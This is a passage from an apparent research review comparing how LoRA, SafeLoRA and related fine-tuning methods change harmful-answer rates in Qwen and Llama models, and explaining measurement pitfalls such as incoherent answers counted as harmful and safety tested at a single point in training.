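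Training a four-billion-weight Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions raised its measured rate of harmful answers from 27.0% to 48.7%, but much of this increase reflected a loss of coherence rather than safety. The model had learned to reply with a single letter, and it often did so even when the question was harmful. The automated judge, Llama Guard, labelled many of these letters unsafe, although a lone letter gives no help with a dangerous request.

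Counting refusals has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues treated an attack as successful unless the response began with a recognised refusal phrase, so a meaningless answer would count as harmful. They repeated the evaluation with a judge model and found that WSR-Tune still offered a favourable trade-off.

A model can also look safe because it has learned little. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts a finished LoRA update using the difference between a model's aligned and base weights. SafeLoRA is a different method from SaLoRA. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B after training on school mathematics.

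| Version | Mathematics (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.9 | 5.1 |
| LoRA, most accurate | 68.5 | 6.9 |
| SafeLoRA, safest | 49.7 | 2.5 |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate | 67.8 | 3.2 |

The safest version lost 83% of LoRA's gain in mathematics. Another setting kept nearly all of the gain and was almost as safe, so selecting only for the lowest rate of harmful answers would have led to a much worse model. SafeLoRA's effects also varied across models. It improved both accuracy and safety when the smaller Qwen learned mathematics, but when the larger one learned science, even the safest SafeLoRA version was less accurate and slightly more harmful than the best LoRA version.

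The conclusion can also depend on when safety is tested and which questions are used. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first one or two passes through the data and less common later. Li and colleagues trained on general instructions for a single pass, so they may have measured LoRA near its least safe point. After mathematics training, the larger Llama looked safer than the original model on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another.

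For a fair test, researchers would therefore have to match OFT and LoRA for accuracy on the new task, check that both models still write coherent answers, and repeat the safety tests throughout training.
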